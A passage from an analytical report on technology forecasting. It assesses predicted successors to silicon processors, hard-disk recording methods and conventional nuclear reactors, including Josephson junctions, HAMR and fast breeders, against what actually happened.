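New materials did help, but as improvements to the silicon transistor. In January 2007, Intel announced that it was replacing the materials of the transistor's gate and its insulation (Intel, 2007). The new hafnium-based insulator could be physically thicker, so it leaked much less current. This let manufacturers keep shrinking silicon transistors, but it did not bring back the steady fall in voltage that had made faster clocks possible.

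### IBM's superconducting switches

Long before Intel's forecasts, IBM had tried to replace silicon with Josephson junctions. A Josephson junction consists of two strips of superconductor, a material that loses all electrical resistance when very cold, separated by an extremely thin insulating film. Current crosses the film without resistance until a small signal switches the junction into a resistive state. In 1966, Juri Matisoo of IBM published a demonstration of a junction that switched in less than a billionth of a second and seemed likely to use very little power.

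*Between research and development* (Mody, 2016) traces the project that followed, which peaked at about 125 people and $20 million a year in the early 1980s. The US National Security Agency paid about a quarter of the cost because it wanted faster machines for breaking Soviet codes. Even Robert Keyes, an IBM physicist known for scepticism about rivals to the transistor, wrote in 1975 that Josephson devices appeared to be "the most likely candidate" for a much faster computer.

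The switches were as fast as promised. *Superconductivity at IBM* (Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen, 2012) reports delays as short as 13 trillionths of a second per switching stage in the late 1970s, which silicon took about 25 more years to match. By 1983, IBM's development line had also shown that such thin films could be controlled well enough to make computer chips, which critics had argued was impossible.

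The project failed because IBM's laboratories in New York and Zurich never designed a reliable cache, the small, fast memory that a fast processor needs beside it. The circuits also suffered from punch-through, in which a switch occasionally failed to reset at the end of a clock cycle. Designers could reduce the risk only by running the machine more slowly.

IBM compared Josephson chips with silicon during the project, which few backers of a successor technology seem to do. In 1980 a committee under Emerson Pugh compared how far each technology could improve over 15 years and estimated that Josephson chips might someday be three to six times as fast as silicon chips using the same power. Twelve of the fifteen members of a later task force voted to stop, but IBM gave a new manager two years to prove the idea. It then asked Pugh for a second comparison, which came out clearly against Josephson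 chips. The company ended the project on 23 September 1983. By then it expected about a threefold advantage at launch, and less as silicon improved.

Both comparisons used the bipolar transistor, the fast, power-hungry kind of silicon switch in IBM's large computers. Bipolar chips ran into a power limit about a decade later, and IBM moved to another silicon transistor, the MOS type that Dennard had analysed. People who doubted the future of bipolar chips were therefore right, but that did not justify switching to superconductors.

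Josephson junctions are now the basic components of the superconducting quantum computers that IBM and Google build. Conventional computing with them is still experimental. In June 2025 the start-up Snowcap Compute announced $23 million in funding for superconducting AI chips, and that Gelsinger was joining its board.

### Gallium arsenide in the Cray-3

Electrons move more easily through gallium arsenide than through silicon, so transistors made from it can switch faster. In 1986 Physics Today listed gallium arsenide among the candidates to replace silicon. Seymour Cray, the best-known designer of supercomputers, had already begun work on a gallium arsenide machine. Cray's company thought the project too risky and in 1989 spun it off as a separate business, Cray Computer.

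One of its machines, the Cray-3, went on loan to the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in May 1993. It ran at 480 MHz, which NCAR's *CCC Cray-3* describes as the fastest clock rate of any supercomputer at the time. The Cray-3 never sold. According to Smith (1995), in *Cash-Starved Cray Computer Closes, Seeks Chapter 11*, the material was brittle and unfamiliar, and the company lost a lot of time getting enough working chips from its own factory. The company also needed special robots to assemble the modules. A national laboratory had ordered a machine but cancelled in December 1991, when Cray Computer missed its targets. Cray's former company released the C-90, which had similar performance, at about the same time.

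Cray Computer went bankrupt in March 1995 after spending more than $200 million. The computer designer Gordon Bell told the Los Angeles Times in *Supercomputer Genius Hits Snag* (1995), "Once you go off the beaten path, you have no guides." Silicon manufacturers could spread the cost of tools and materials over a huge market, while Cray Computer had to pay for nearly everything itself. Within about two years, Digital Equipment was selling a workstation with a 500 MHz silicon processor. Gallium arsenide is now common in the radio amplifiers of mobile phones, in lasers and in solar cells for spacecraft, but mainstream processors still use silicon.

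### Kurzweil's next paradigm

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made a broader forecast. In Kurzweil's account, computing had already passed through five "paradigms": electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each took over as the one before it ran out of room to improve. This is the same chain of S-curves, but Kurzweil also claimed that the next curve arrives in time because a visible limit puts pressure on researchers to find a replacement.

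Around 2002 Kurzweil expected the sixth paradigm, three-dimensional molecular computing, to arrive in "ten or 15 years". He thought this would be well before the end of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The leading candidate was the carbon nanotube, a cylinder of carbon atoms about a nanometre across that can serve as the channel of a very small, efficient transistor. In late 2007 he called the forecast mainstream and said that a nanotube circuit would reach the market the following year (Kurzweil 2007).

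Nanotubes are difficult to make into chips because the usual production methods yield a mixture of semiconducting tubes, which can switch off, and metallic ones, which cannot. Manufacturers also have to place enormous numbers of tubes precisely. In 2019 researchers at MIT built a working processor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, when commercial silicon processors had billions. Nanotube processors were still laboratory devices in 2026.

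Kurzweil did better in predicting that chips would use the third dimension. Samsung began mass production of flash memory with vertically stacked cells in 2013, and the memory in today's AI processors comes in stacks of chips. Both use silicon. The pressure Kurzweil described led to a great deal of research on nanotubes, but it also drove work on silicon, which had a long head start.

### Several processors on one chip

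Engineers call each processor on a shared chip a core. Gelsinger's 2001 paper gives the argument for having several, citing Pollack's rule, an Intel engineer's observation that a processor's performance grows only with the square root of its area. Doubling a core's area gives about 1.4 times the performance, while two cores of the original area can do nearly twice the work if there is work for both.

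Power consumption is another reason to use multiple cores. If designers can cut both voltage and frequency by a fifth, each core's power falls to 0.8³ of its original level, or about half. Two such cores use about as much power as one at full speed and together do 1.6 times as much work. IBM had already adopted a multicore design for its POWER4 chip by 2001, and Intel began selling dual-core desktop processors in 2005.

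The gain depends on dividing the work, and most programs contain steps that have to wait for earlier ones. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, used this point in 1967 to defend the single fast processor. Amdahl's law gives the greatest possible speedup:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the original running time that can be divided among the cores, and n is the number of cores. If p is 95 per cent and a chip has 16 cores, the speedup is 1 / (0.05 + 0.95/16), or 9.1. With 64 cores it is 15.4, and with 1,024 it is 19.6. The speedup can never exceed 1/0.05, or 20, because the remaining 5 per cent takes just as long however many cores there are.

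Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same size. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors often take on larger problems, in which the part that cannot be divided among processors takes up a smaller share of the time. A weather forecaster, for example, can use a finer grid to get more detail, though this doesn't help someone who wants the same forecast sooner.

### The slowdown and the graphics processor

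Hennessy and Patterson's textbook charts how fast leading processors have run a standard set of programs since 1978. The doubling times below follow from its growth rates.

| Period | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | over 6 years |
| Since 2015 | 9% | 8 years |

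The later figures probably overstate the speed of a single core, because many of the chips had four to eight cores and since 2007 the fastest results have come from software that automatically divides some of the work among them. According to *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012), Bill Dally of Nvidia, which makes graphics processors, predicted that the speed of a single sequence of instructions would grow 19 per cent a year and later estimated that the growth had been closer to 5 per cent. Nvidia benefits when people lose faith in ordinary processors, but both of Dally's figures are well below 52 per cent.

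Graphics processors kept getting faster. These chips calculate the colours of millions of points on a screen, and since the points hardly depend on one another, thousands of simple arithmetic units can work on them at once. Nvidia's top consumer card of 2010, the GTX 480, had 480 such units running at 1.4 GHz and could perform 1.3 trillion operations a second. The RTX 5090 of January 2025 has 21,760 units at 2.4 GHz and can perform 105 trillion. Speed therefore grew by about 34 per cent a year, mostly from adding units. The newer card uses more than twice as much power. It also costs four times as much, so operations per dollar rose about 20-fold, or 22 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation.

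Operations per second measures total parallel throughput and is a poor guide to how fast one program runs. Graphics, many scientific simulations and training language models all benefit from parallel throughput, which is why AI companies buy so many of these chips.

### Which measure recovered

Advocates of Josephson junctions and gallium arsenide expected silicon to fall behind in the 1980s and 1990s, but the performance of silicon processors grew fastest between 1986 and 2003. Power eventually limited that growth. Gelsinger had correctly identified this limit three years before Intel cancelled Tejas, though he also predicted clock rates that it would rule out.

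None of the three new switching devices entered wide use in general-purpose processors. Josephson computers are still not in wide use more than forty years after IBM gave them up, and the period in which Kurzweil expected molecular circuits ended around 2017. Multicore chips arrived within a few years of Gelsinger's proposal, so he correctly predicted what the industry would do next.

But multicore chips did not restore the original trend. If speeds had kept growing by 52 per cent a year, processors would have become about 2,900 times faster between 2003 and 2022. At the actual growth rates given in the textbook, they became about 15 times faster, and some of that gain came from using extra cores.

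The same history can be called a success if progress is measured by parallel throughput instead. Using that measure is fair if the forecaster chose it beforehand. Kurzweil's charts plotted computing power against cost, so the growth of graphics processors supports the trend he predicted, though not his prediction of molecular circuits. It doesn't support Intel's forecasts of 10 and 30 GHz, because they specified a clock rate.

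Not everyone who relied on faster processors benefited from processors with more cores. Before 2004, a company could make its existing software run much faster by buying a new computer. Afterwards, programmers had to divide the work among cores themselves, which the textbook calls a major new burden in many cases. A program in which every step needs the previous step's result can use only one of the RTX 5090's 21,760 arithmetic units at a time.

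## Disk storage: one successor on time, one many years late

Within a few years of each other, hard disk manufacturers named two successors that they expected to keep storage density rising. Perpendicular recording went on sale in 2005 and raised density as they had hoped. Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), which the American manufacturer Seagate planned to adopt by 2010, did not ship in volume until late 2024. The makers and buyers were largely the same, so the difference must come mostly from the technologies and from how early people began to count on them.

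A hard disk stores data on spinning platters coated with a thin magnetic film. A head flies just above the surface and magnetises small patches of the film in one of two directions. Areal density is the number of bits stored per square inch of platter. Khan (2025) puts it at about 2,000 for IBM's first disk drive in the 1950s and about 60 billion, or 60 gigabits (Gb), in 2003. According to the Computer History Museum's *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives*, density grew by 40 per cent a year for decades, doubling about every two years.

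### The superparamagnetic limit

The film is made of tiny magnetic grains, and in the drives of the 1990s each bit covered several hundred of them. A bit with too few grains gives a noisy signal, so manufacturers who want smaller bits generally have to make the grains smaller too. But heat can flip a grain that is too small. The risk depends on the ratio of the grain's magnetic energy to its thermal energy:

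stability ratio = K × V / (k × T)

K is the energy per unit volume that holds the magnetisation in its direction, V is the grain's volume, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. The average time before a grain flips grows exponentially with the ratio KV/kT. If heat gives a grain about a billion chances a second to flip, it will last on average 3.6 billion years at a ratio of 60, seven and a half years at 40, and three hours at 30.

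An average ratio of 40 is too low for a drive that its owner will replace in five years, because grains vary in size and the smaller ones lose their direction sooner. On a disk with an average ratio of 60, a grain with half the average volume has a ratio of 30 and will lose its direction within hours. Weller and Moser (1999), in *Thermal effect limits in ultrahigh-density magnetic recording*, found that recorded data began to decay at a ratio of about 35, and estimated that a disk needed a ratio of about 60 to store 40 Gb per square inch for ten years.

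If a manufacturer halves the width of the grains and keeps the film equally thick, each grain's volume falls to a quarter, so K has to rise fourfold to keep the same ratio. This requires a magnetically harder material, and the field needed to flip a grain deliberately rises roughly in proportion to K. The head therefore has to produce about four times the field, but the materials available for its magnetic tip limit the field it can produce. Engineers call this conflict between small grains, stable data and writable material a trilemma. The superparamagnetic limit is the density at which they can no longer satisfy all three demands.

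Charap, Lu and He (1997), in *Thermal stability of recorded information at high densities*, simulated how heat degrades data on the drives of the day. Weller and Moser give their predicted limit as about 40 Gb per square inch, and Semiconductor Digest reports other predictions from 36 to 100. Drives had passed 40 by 2003 without changing to a new recording method. Charap, Lu and He had assumed the heads then available, a habit Henderson also found among lithography experts. Engineers had also developed a film with two coupled magnetic layers that lost much less signal to heat. Still, the prediction was off by a modest factor, whereas optical lithography eventually beat its predicted limit almost fortyfold.

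### Perpendicular recording

All these predictions concerned longitudinal recording, in which the magnetisation lies flat along the track, like bar magnets laid end to end. Where neighbouring bits point in opposite directions, matching poles face each other and weaken both bits. In 1976 Shun-ichi Iwasaki, a professor at Tohoku University in Japan, demonstrated the advantages of standing the magnets upright. Upright neighbours that point in opposite directions help stabilise each other. A soft magnetic layer under the recording film can also draw the head's field straight down through the grains, which lets the head write on material whose magnetisation is harder to reverse.

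Weller and Moser listed perpendicular recording in 1999 as one of several ways past the limit, along with squarer bits, better signal processing and patterned media, which store each bit in a single grain at a fixed position. By November 2002, perpendicular recording was the favourite. Internet News' *Seagate Demonstrates Record Storage Areal Density* (2002) reported that growth in longitudinal recording was beginning to slow and that Seagate had demonstrated over 100 Gb per square inch with the perpendicular method. Toshiba sold the first perpendicular drive in 2005.

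The table shows the highest density of any drive on sale at the time. The 2003 figure comes from Khan, the 2008 to 2021 figures come from Lauhoff and Decad (2024) of IBM, and the last figure comes from Lauhoff (2026).

| Year | Highest density shipped (Gb per square inch) | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | about 60 | |
| 2008 | 380 | 45% |
| 2010 | 635 | 29% |
| 2015 | 1,000 | 10% |
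| 2021 | 1,300 | 4% |
| 2025 | about 2,130 | 13% |

From 2003 to 2010 recording density grew by an average of 40 per cent a year, the same as the long-run rate, so the change in recording method caused no visible break in the trend. Growth then stalled near the level Seagate had foreseen. In March 2004 its head of research, Mark Kryder, estimated in Tom's Hardware's *Seagate eyes TeraByte harddrive platters by 2010* that perpendicular recording might reach one terabit (Tb, or 1,000 Gb) per square inch. The Computer History Museum describes the method as nearly exhausted at about 1.2 Tb per square inch in 2023.

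### Twenty years of dates for heat-assisted recording

HAMR gets round the trilemma by making the film easy to write on only during writing. Seagate (2002) described the method when demonstrating it that August. A laser heats the spot where the bit will go, the head magnetises it, and rapid cooling fixes the result. The film can therefore be made of a material, such as an iron-platinum alloy, that no ordinary head could write on cold. Seagate expected bits to become unstable within five to ten years if density kept growing, and said that HAMR, combined with self-ordering magnetic particles, would ultimately allow 50 Tb per square inch.

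The 2002 announcement gave no launch date, but in 2004 Seagate said it intended to switch by 2010. Other dates followed:

| Forecast made | Forecaster | HAMR drives due |
|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | Seagate | by 2010 |
| November 2013 | Seagate | around 2016 |
| October 2014 | TDK, a maker of disk heads | 2015 or 2016 |
| November 2014 | Advanced Storage Technology Consortium (ASTC) | by 2017 |
| May 2017 | Seagate | late 2018 |

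CDRinfo's *ASTC Says 100 TB HDDs Coming in 2025* (2014) describes the roadmap in which the ASTC, a joint research forum for the industry, gave its date. Volume shipments began in late 2024, so in every row the actual wait was at least three times as long as the forecast. Forecasters did not get noticeably better at estimating the wait as shipments drew nearer.

The heating was the hardest part. At 3 Tb per square inch, a bit measures 21 by 10 nm (Trantham, 2026, *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era*). Laser light has a wavelength of several hundred nanometres, so diffraction prevents a lens from focusing it on anything that small. Engineers had to build a near-field transducer, a tiny metal structure that concentrates the light's energy into a spot much smaller than its wavelength, and mount it with a laser on a moving head. The transducer heats the film to over 400 °C, and heating, writing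 and cooling together take about a nanosecond.

The head has to repeat this for years without damaging itself, the platter or neighboring bits. Ordinary platters could not withstand the heat, so suppliers developed special glass with coatings to control how the heat spreads. Seagate reported in 2017 that a single head could reliably transfer over two petabytes (two million gigabytes), and in 2019 it specified a life of four petabytes. Cloud companies still had to test the drives themselves before trusting them with customers' data.

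Meanwhile, manufacturers increased drive capacity in other ways. They filled drives with helium instead of air, which let them fit in more platters, and they overlapped the tracks like roof shingles. According to eTeknix's *Seagate Roadmap Reveals 100TB HAMR HDDs by 2025*, Seagate meant to retire perpendicular recording by 2020, at a maximum of 16 terabytes (TB) per drive. But in October 2026 Western Digital, Seagate's main rival, was selling perpendicular drives of up to 40 TB. At 1.2 Tb per square inch, a platter holds roughly 2 TB, so a 40 TB drive would need about twenty platters, far more than fit in the case. Overlapping tracks and other refinements have evidently taken perpendicular recording well past its expected limit.

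### The 2025 roadmap and the 2025 drives

The ASTC's 2014 roadmap is unusually easy to check because it gave a number and a year. Computerworld reported that the consortium predicted densities of up to 10 Tb per square inch by 2025, up from 0.86 at the time and enough for a 100 TB drive. AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014) gives the assumed growth rate as 30 per cent a year.

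Density in 2025 was 2.13 Tb per square inch, about a fifth of the target, and Seagate's largest HAMR drive held 36 TB. Density had grown by an average of 8 to 9 per cent a year since the roadmap. The consortium had assumed that HAMR and patterned media would bring growth back to near the old rate, but HAMR arrived seven years late and patterned media are still not in production.

HAMR is now an ordinary commercial product. Seagate (2026) announced in March that drives of up to 44 TB were shipping in volume to two large cloud companies. By July, HAMR made up 40 per cent of its shipments of nearline drives (high-capacity drives for data centres), according to 华商网's *希捷HAMR产能已卖到2028年* (2026). Mellor (2026), in *Seagate HAMRing customers*, reports that Seagate shipped 195 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes) of nearline storage in the final quarter of its 2026 financial year. For comparison,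 Lauhoff puts the total for all disk drives at about 1,645 exabytes a year.

Other makers are further behind. In early 2025, Western Digital planned to use HAMR for 36 to 44 TB drives by 2026, as TechRadar reported in *Beyond 100TB, here's how Western Digital is betting on heat dot magnetic*. It now expects volume shipments in the first half of 2027, according to 鲍's *西部数据电话会*, an account of its October results call.

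One of Seagate's older predictions may yet come true. In *Seagate reaches 1 terabit per square inch milestone with new technology demonstration* (2012), the company promised drives of up to 60 TB in the ten years after HAMR's introduction. According to Tom's Hardware, Seagate now plans 60 TB drives for 2029 or 2030, well within ten years of the actual launch. The prediction is safe partly because the ten years are counted from the launch, so HAMR's delay does not count against it.

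### Why one was ready and the other was not

The two methods took about equally long to develop, counting from the start of serious research. Perpendicular recording took 29 years from Iwasaki's demonstration to Toshiba's drive. Seagate began work on HAMR in the late 1990s and shipped it in volume about 26 years later. The industry began to rely on perpendicular recording after most of its development time had passed, but set a date for HAMR within a few years of starting work on it. To meet the 2010 date, Seagate would have had to develop HAMR, the more complicated method, in less than half the time perpendicular recording had taken.

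Perpendicular recording needed a redesigned head and a new arrangement of magnetic layers. HAMR needed those too, plus a laser, a transducer, a new alloy and new glass, and manufacturers could not sell a drive until all of these parts could work together for years. The need to make many new parts work together also delayed extreme ultraviolet lithography. In Adner and Kapoor's framework, perpendicular recording had few remaining obstacles and faced an incumbent with little room left to improve, while HAMR had serious obstacles and faced an incumbent that manufacturers could still improve.

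Laboratory results at the time were a useful warning that HAMR would be late. Seagate's perpendicular demonstration in 2002 was denser than the best drives of the following year. But in early 2009, a year before Seagate had planned to switch to HAMR, the technology had reached only 250 Gb per square inch in the laboratory, about half the density of perpendicular drives on sale that year. A successor that is still behind the incumbent in the laboratory is unlikely to replace it within a year or two.

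Lack of money is another possible explanation. Flash memory, which stores data on chips, replaced disks in most personal computers, and annual disk sales fell from 652 million drives in 2010 to 122 million in 2023, according to Lauhoff and Decad. Manufacturers then had to spread development costs over fewer drives, which may well have slowed HAMR in later years. But lack of money can't explain why Seagate missed its first date, because sales were at their highest in the series in 2010.

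### Scoring the two successors

Longitudinal recording reached its limit roughly where forecasters in the 1990s predicted, though Charap and colleagues' figure was too low. Perpendicular recording entered wide use in time. The 1999 and 2002 forecasts gave no launch date, so any delay can't be measured strictly, but perpendicular drives were on sale two years before the earliest date Seagate expected bits to become unstable. The technology kept density growing at the old rate for only about five years, until about 2010, but that still makes it the clearest success so far among successors to stalled or threatened trends in computing.

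The forecast for HAMR was right that perpendicular recording would run into difficulties. Perpendicular drives reached 1 Tb per square inch in about 2015, five years later than Seagate had planned, and density then rose very slowly. HAMR entered wide use fourteen years after the forecast date of 2010, and so far only one manufacturer's HAMR drives are widely used.

HAMR has not restored the trend. If density had grown by 40 per cent a year since 2010, drives in 2025 would have stored about 99 Tb per square inch. That is 46 times the actual figure and twice the density that Seagate described in 2002 as HAMR's ultimate potential. Denser disks have not recently made storage cheaper for buyers either. Western Digital charged 28 per cent more per terabyte in its latest quarter than a year earlier, helped by strong demand from AI companies. Density has grown faster since HAMR arrived, but Khan's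 outlook puts density at 4 Tb per square inch in 2028 and 10 Tb only in 2040. That is growth of 8 per cent a year after 2028, about the same as the average during the stall.

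## Nuclear fuel: the fast breeder reactor

From the 1950s to the 1970s, energy planners expected the number of nuclear reactors to double about every ten years, and they expected the resulting shortage of cheap uranium to threaten further growth. Their predicted successor to the ordinary water-cooled reactor was the fast breeder, which makes more fuel than it uses. Governments spent tens of billions of dollars on breeders, but the world now has only a handful of them, and uranium is still plentiful.

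### How a breeder makes fuel

Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that ordinary reactors split to release energy. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which they leave mostly unused. According to *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* (Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues, 2010), a history from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), it takes 9 kilograms of natural uranium to make one kilogram of typical reactor fuel, which yields 53 megawatt-days of heat. Splitting every atom in the 9 kilograms would yield about 9,000 megawatt-days, so an ordinary reactor extracts roughly 0.6 per cent of the energy in the uranium.

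A fuel atom releases two or three neutrons when it splits, and one of them has to split another atom to keep the chain reaction going. If a uranium-238 atom absorbs one of the others, it becomes uranium-239, which decays in two steps into plutonium-239, another usable fuel. Ordinary reactors make some plutonium this way, but not enough to replace the uranium-235 they use up. A breeder has to make more than one new fuel atom for each one it uses, even though some neutrons escape or are wasted.

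Plutonium releases enough neutrons for breeding if fast neutrons strike it. A breeder's core is therefore over 20 per cent fissile material, usually plutonium, surrounded by a blanket of uranium-238 that catches escaping neutrons. Designers also have to avoid water as a coolant, because its hydrogen slows the neutrons down. In principle, a breeder can get about a hundred times as much energy from each kilogram of uranium as a conventional reactor can.

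A breeder builds up surplus plutonium slowly. *The Economics of Reprocessing Versus Direct Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (Bunn, Holdren and colleagues, 2005) describes a typical design that makes up to 1.25 kilograms of plutonium for each kilogram it uses. At that rate, the reactor gains about 0.3 kilograms a year per megawatt of capacity but needs about 11 kilograms per megawatt to start up, so one breeder would take nearly forty years to make the starting fuel for a second. Designs with metal fuel can breed faster, but a fleet that doubled every ten years would still have needed a great deal of plutonium from ordinary reactors' spent fuel.

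### 540 breeders by 2000

The forecasts came from official bodies, most of which were also promoting the technology. A large reactor has a capacity of about one gigawatt (GW).

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Japan Atomic Energy Commission | first commercial breeder by the late 1980s | none |
| 1969 | US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) | commercial breeders from 1984 | none |
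| 1974 | AEC | about 2,000 GW of US nuclear capacity in 2008 | about 100 GW |
| about 1974 | International Atomic Energy Agency | up to 4,450 GW worldwide by 2000 | about 370 GW in 2007 |
| 1976 | André Giraud, head of France's atomic energy commission | 540 commercial breeders worldwide in 2000 | none of the size Giraud meant |

The AEC believed that American uranium could support less than 1,000 GW of ordinary reactors, so breeders would have had to supply at least half of the total capacity it forecast for 2008. Giraud expected France to have 20 of the 540 breeders, and forecast 2,766 worldwide by 2025.

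### What sodium did to the reactors

All the demonstration breeders used liquid sodium as coolant. Sodium carries heat well and boils only at 883 °C, so the reactor can run at low pressure, which is a safety advantage. But sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, and only a thin metal wall separates it from the water in the steam generators. It also becomes radioactive in the core. Designers therefore put a second sodium circuit between the reactor and the steam generators, which adds to the cost. Before repairing parts inside the reactor, operators may have to remove the fuel, drain the sodium and clean out what remains, which can take months or years.

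In 1956 Admiral Hyman Rickover decided to replace the sodium-cooled reactor in a US Navy submarine, describing such reactors as "expensive to build, complex to operate" and slow to repair.

The main American project, a 350-megawatt demonstration plant at Clinch River in Tennessee, was never completed. In 1972 the AEC estimated that it would cost $699 million and start in 1979. The estimate rose to $1.7 billion by 1974 and more than $4 billion by 1983. President Carter tried to stop the project in 1977, partly because India had made a nuclear explosive in 1974 with plutonium separated for its breeder programme. Congress ended funding in October 1983, after about $1.7 billion had been spent on designs and components.

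France built a full-sized breeder, the 1,200-megawatt Superphénix, and connected it to the grid in January 1986. The following year sodium leaked from a fuel storage tank that engineers could not repair, and they needed ten months to devise another way of loading fuel. Air later got into the sodium, and the turbine hall's roof collapsed under snow. By December 1996 the reactor had produced less than 7 per cent of the electricity it could have made at full power. It cost about 65 billion francs ($14 billion in 2007 money), including dismantling. All its electricity was worth about 2 billion francs at the price French auditors assumed. A new government that included the Green Party closed it, but almost half of its lifetime output had come in its last year, so its supporters can fairly say that it was starting to work.

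Japan's 280-megawatt Monju reactor first sustained a chain reaction in 1994. In December 1995 a sodium leak caused a serious fire, and the reactor's operator tried to cover up the accident. Monju restarted briefly in 2010, and the government decided in 2016 to dismantle it. Its construction had cost 590 billion yen.

The Russian BN series has the best record among fast breeders. The BN-350, in what is now Kazakhstan, ran from 1972 to 1999 despite a major sodium fire in its second year. The BN-600 has operated since 1980 and has produced over 70 per cent of its possible output. It had 27 sodium leaks by 1997, 14 of which caused fires, but its builders had put the steam generators in separate bunkers and included a spare, so the plant could keep running during repairs. These reactors show that engineers can manage sodium, but not that breeding is economic, because both ran mostly on enriched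 uranium and so used up the scarce isotope that breeders were supposed to save.

Estimates of total spending on fast breeder reactors depend on what they count. *History and status of fast breeder reactor programs worldwide* (2010), an IPFM press release, says that six countries spent over $50 billion. In the full history, however, about $50 billion is what Western countries and Japan reported spending on research into all fission reactors, including breeders. That figure leaves out spending by Russia and India and most of France's. *It's time to give up on breeder reactors* (2010), IPFM's summary of an article by several of the same researchers, puts research and development at $100 billion over sixty years. Both exact totals are doubtful, but "tens of billions" is safe because Superphénix and the Soviet and Russian programme alone cost about $26 billion.

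### The shortage that never arrived

Advocates of breeders assumed that nuclear power would grow rapidly and that uranium would be scarce. Construction began on 40 reactors worldwide in 1975, 13 in 1985 and one in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident. The Soviet Union planned to add 67 GW in the 1980s but added 25.

The price of uranium rose from $6 a pound in 1973 to $40 in 1976. Much of this rise came from the forecasts, since buyers were preparing for an enormous expansion of nuclear power. When the expansion failed to happen, the industry had large stockpiles to sell off, and by the time Superphénix started, the price had fallen to about $15. Prospectors had meanwhile found large deposits in Kazakhstan.

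By 2007, known uranium recoverable for less than $130 a kilogram came to 5.5 million tons, about eighty years' supply at that year's rate of use. National agencies expected to find another 7.6 million tons at the same cost. Higher prices also make poorer ores worth mining, and one geological estimate is that a tenfold drop in grade makes about three hundred times as much uranium recoverable.

Ordinary reactors can afford more expensive ore because fuel is a small part of their costs. At $130 a kilogram, uranium adds about 0.3 cents to a kilowatt-hour, or 5 per cent of the cost of electricity from a new reactor. Ordinary reactors could therefore stay in use much longer by buying more expensive ore, a possibility planners missed when they treated the uranium supply as fixed.

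### How dear uranium has to be

A breeder saves uranium but costs more to build, and its owner has to reprocess spent fuel to extract plutonium. The breeder pays off only when uranium is expensive enough for the savings to cover these extra costs. Bunn, Fetter and colleagues (2003) calculated this break-even price in *The Economics of Reprocessing vs. Direct Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel*. In their central case, a breeder costs $200 more per kilowatt of capacity than an ordinary reactor.

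The result is fairly easy to reproduce:

1. Start-up costs, a reserve for overruns and interest during construction turn the extra $200 into about $290. A regulated utility has to recover 12.3 per cent of that each year, or about $36.
2. At 85 per cent of full output, a kilowatt of capacity produces 7,446 kilowatt-hours a year, so the extra building cost adds nearly 0.5 cents to each.
3. With uranium at $40 a kilogram, its price in 2003, the breeder's fuel cycle costs just over 0.2 cents more per kilowatt-hour. The total disadvantage is about 0.7 cents.
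4. Every $100 on the price of uranium adds about 0.23 cents to the ordinary reactor's costs. Closing the gap takes a rise of about $300, to $340 a kilogram.

The 2005 version of the study shows how much the answer depends on the building cost:

| Extra building cost per kilowatt | Break-even uranium price per kilogram |
|---|---|
| $0 | $134 |
| $200 | $340 |
| $400 | $560 |

Government financing lowers the middle figure to about $220, and a private owner's higher cost of capital raises it to about $570.

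At the end of 2025 uranium cost around $80 a pound of oxide, which is about $210 per kilogram of uranium, or very roughly $120 in 2003 money. The price has tripled in real terms since the first study but is still about a third of the central break-even figure. It is close to the $134 at which a breeder would break even if it cost no more to build than an ordinary reactor, so the economic case for breeders now depends mainly on building costs.

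Here the evidence is against the breeder. Russian engineers estimated that the BN-800, the BN-600's larger successor, would cost about 40 per cent more per kilowatt than a standard Russian reactor. Cochran and colleagues write that few people expect a gap of less than 25 per cent, or about $1,000 per kilowatt. Extending the table to that figure gives a break-even price above $1,000 a kilogram. The calculation also favours the breeder by treating the starting plutonium as free. Bunn and colleagues estimate that if the owner had to pay for it, the net cost would be about $200 per kilowatt. That would bring the break-even price back to $340 even if the breeder otherwise cost no more to build.

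Their own forecast was that ordinary reactors without reprocessing would stay cheaper for at least fifty years. It has held for the first twenty-one.

### Security, waste and the very long run

Defenders of breeders have good reason to look beyond the average price of uranium, because a country that cannot rely on imports may accept more expensive electricity in return for its own fuel supply. India was in that position until 2008, when supplier countries lifted a ban on nuclear trade with it. Its known uranium could support only about 10 GW of its heavy-water reactors, though that limit depends on the price of uranium. M. V. Ramana, who wrote the Indian chapter of the IPFM history, calculated that power from India's prototype breeder would cost 80 per cent more than power from new heavy-water reactors, and that uranium would have to reach $1,375 a kilogram to close the gap.

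Another argument for breeders is that they would leave less waste to bury for thousands of years, because fast neutrons can split the long-lived heavy elements in spent fuel. But a US National Academy of Sciences review concluded in 1996 that cutting the stock of these elements by 99 per cent would take hundreds of years of recycling. Bunn and colleagues estimated that this would pay only if burying spent fuel cost about $3,000 a kilogram, and the actual cost was around $400. The waste argument also became prominent only after the expected uranium shortage had failed to appear, so it does not support the original forecast.

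The case for breeding is much stronger over a long enough period. A ton of average rock contains about three grams of uranium, and splitting all of that uranium would release nearly ten times the energy of a ton of coal. With efficient breeders, uranium would be practically inexhaustible. Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote the Russian chapter of the IPFM history, rejected the overview's pessimism about the future of breeders. IPFM is a group of arms-control experts with reasons to dislike plutonium, but the reactors' output and shutdowns are on the public record.

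### India, Russia and China in 2026

India began building its 500-megawatt prototype breeder in 2004 and expected to finish it in 2010. In *While the World Watched Iran, India Quietly Made a Nuclear Breakthrough* (April 2026), Pereira hailed a reactor that makes its own fuel. Even if the prototype enters full service soon, it will be more than sixteen years late. An older, much smaller test breeder now supplies heat to a pilot hydrogen plant, according to The Week's *India advances clean energy push with world's first nuclear-powered hydrogen production facility* (2026).

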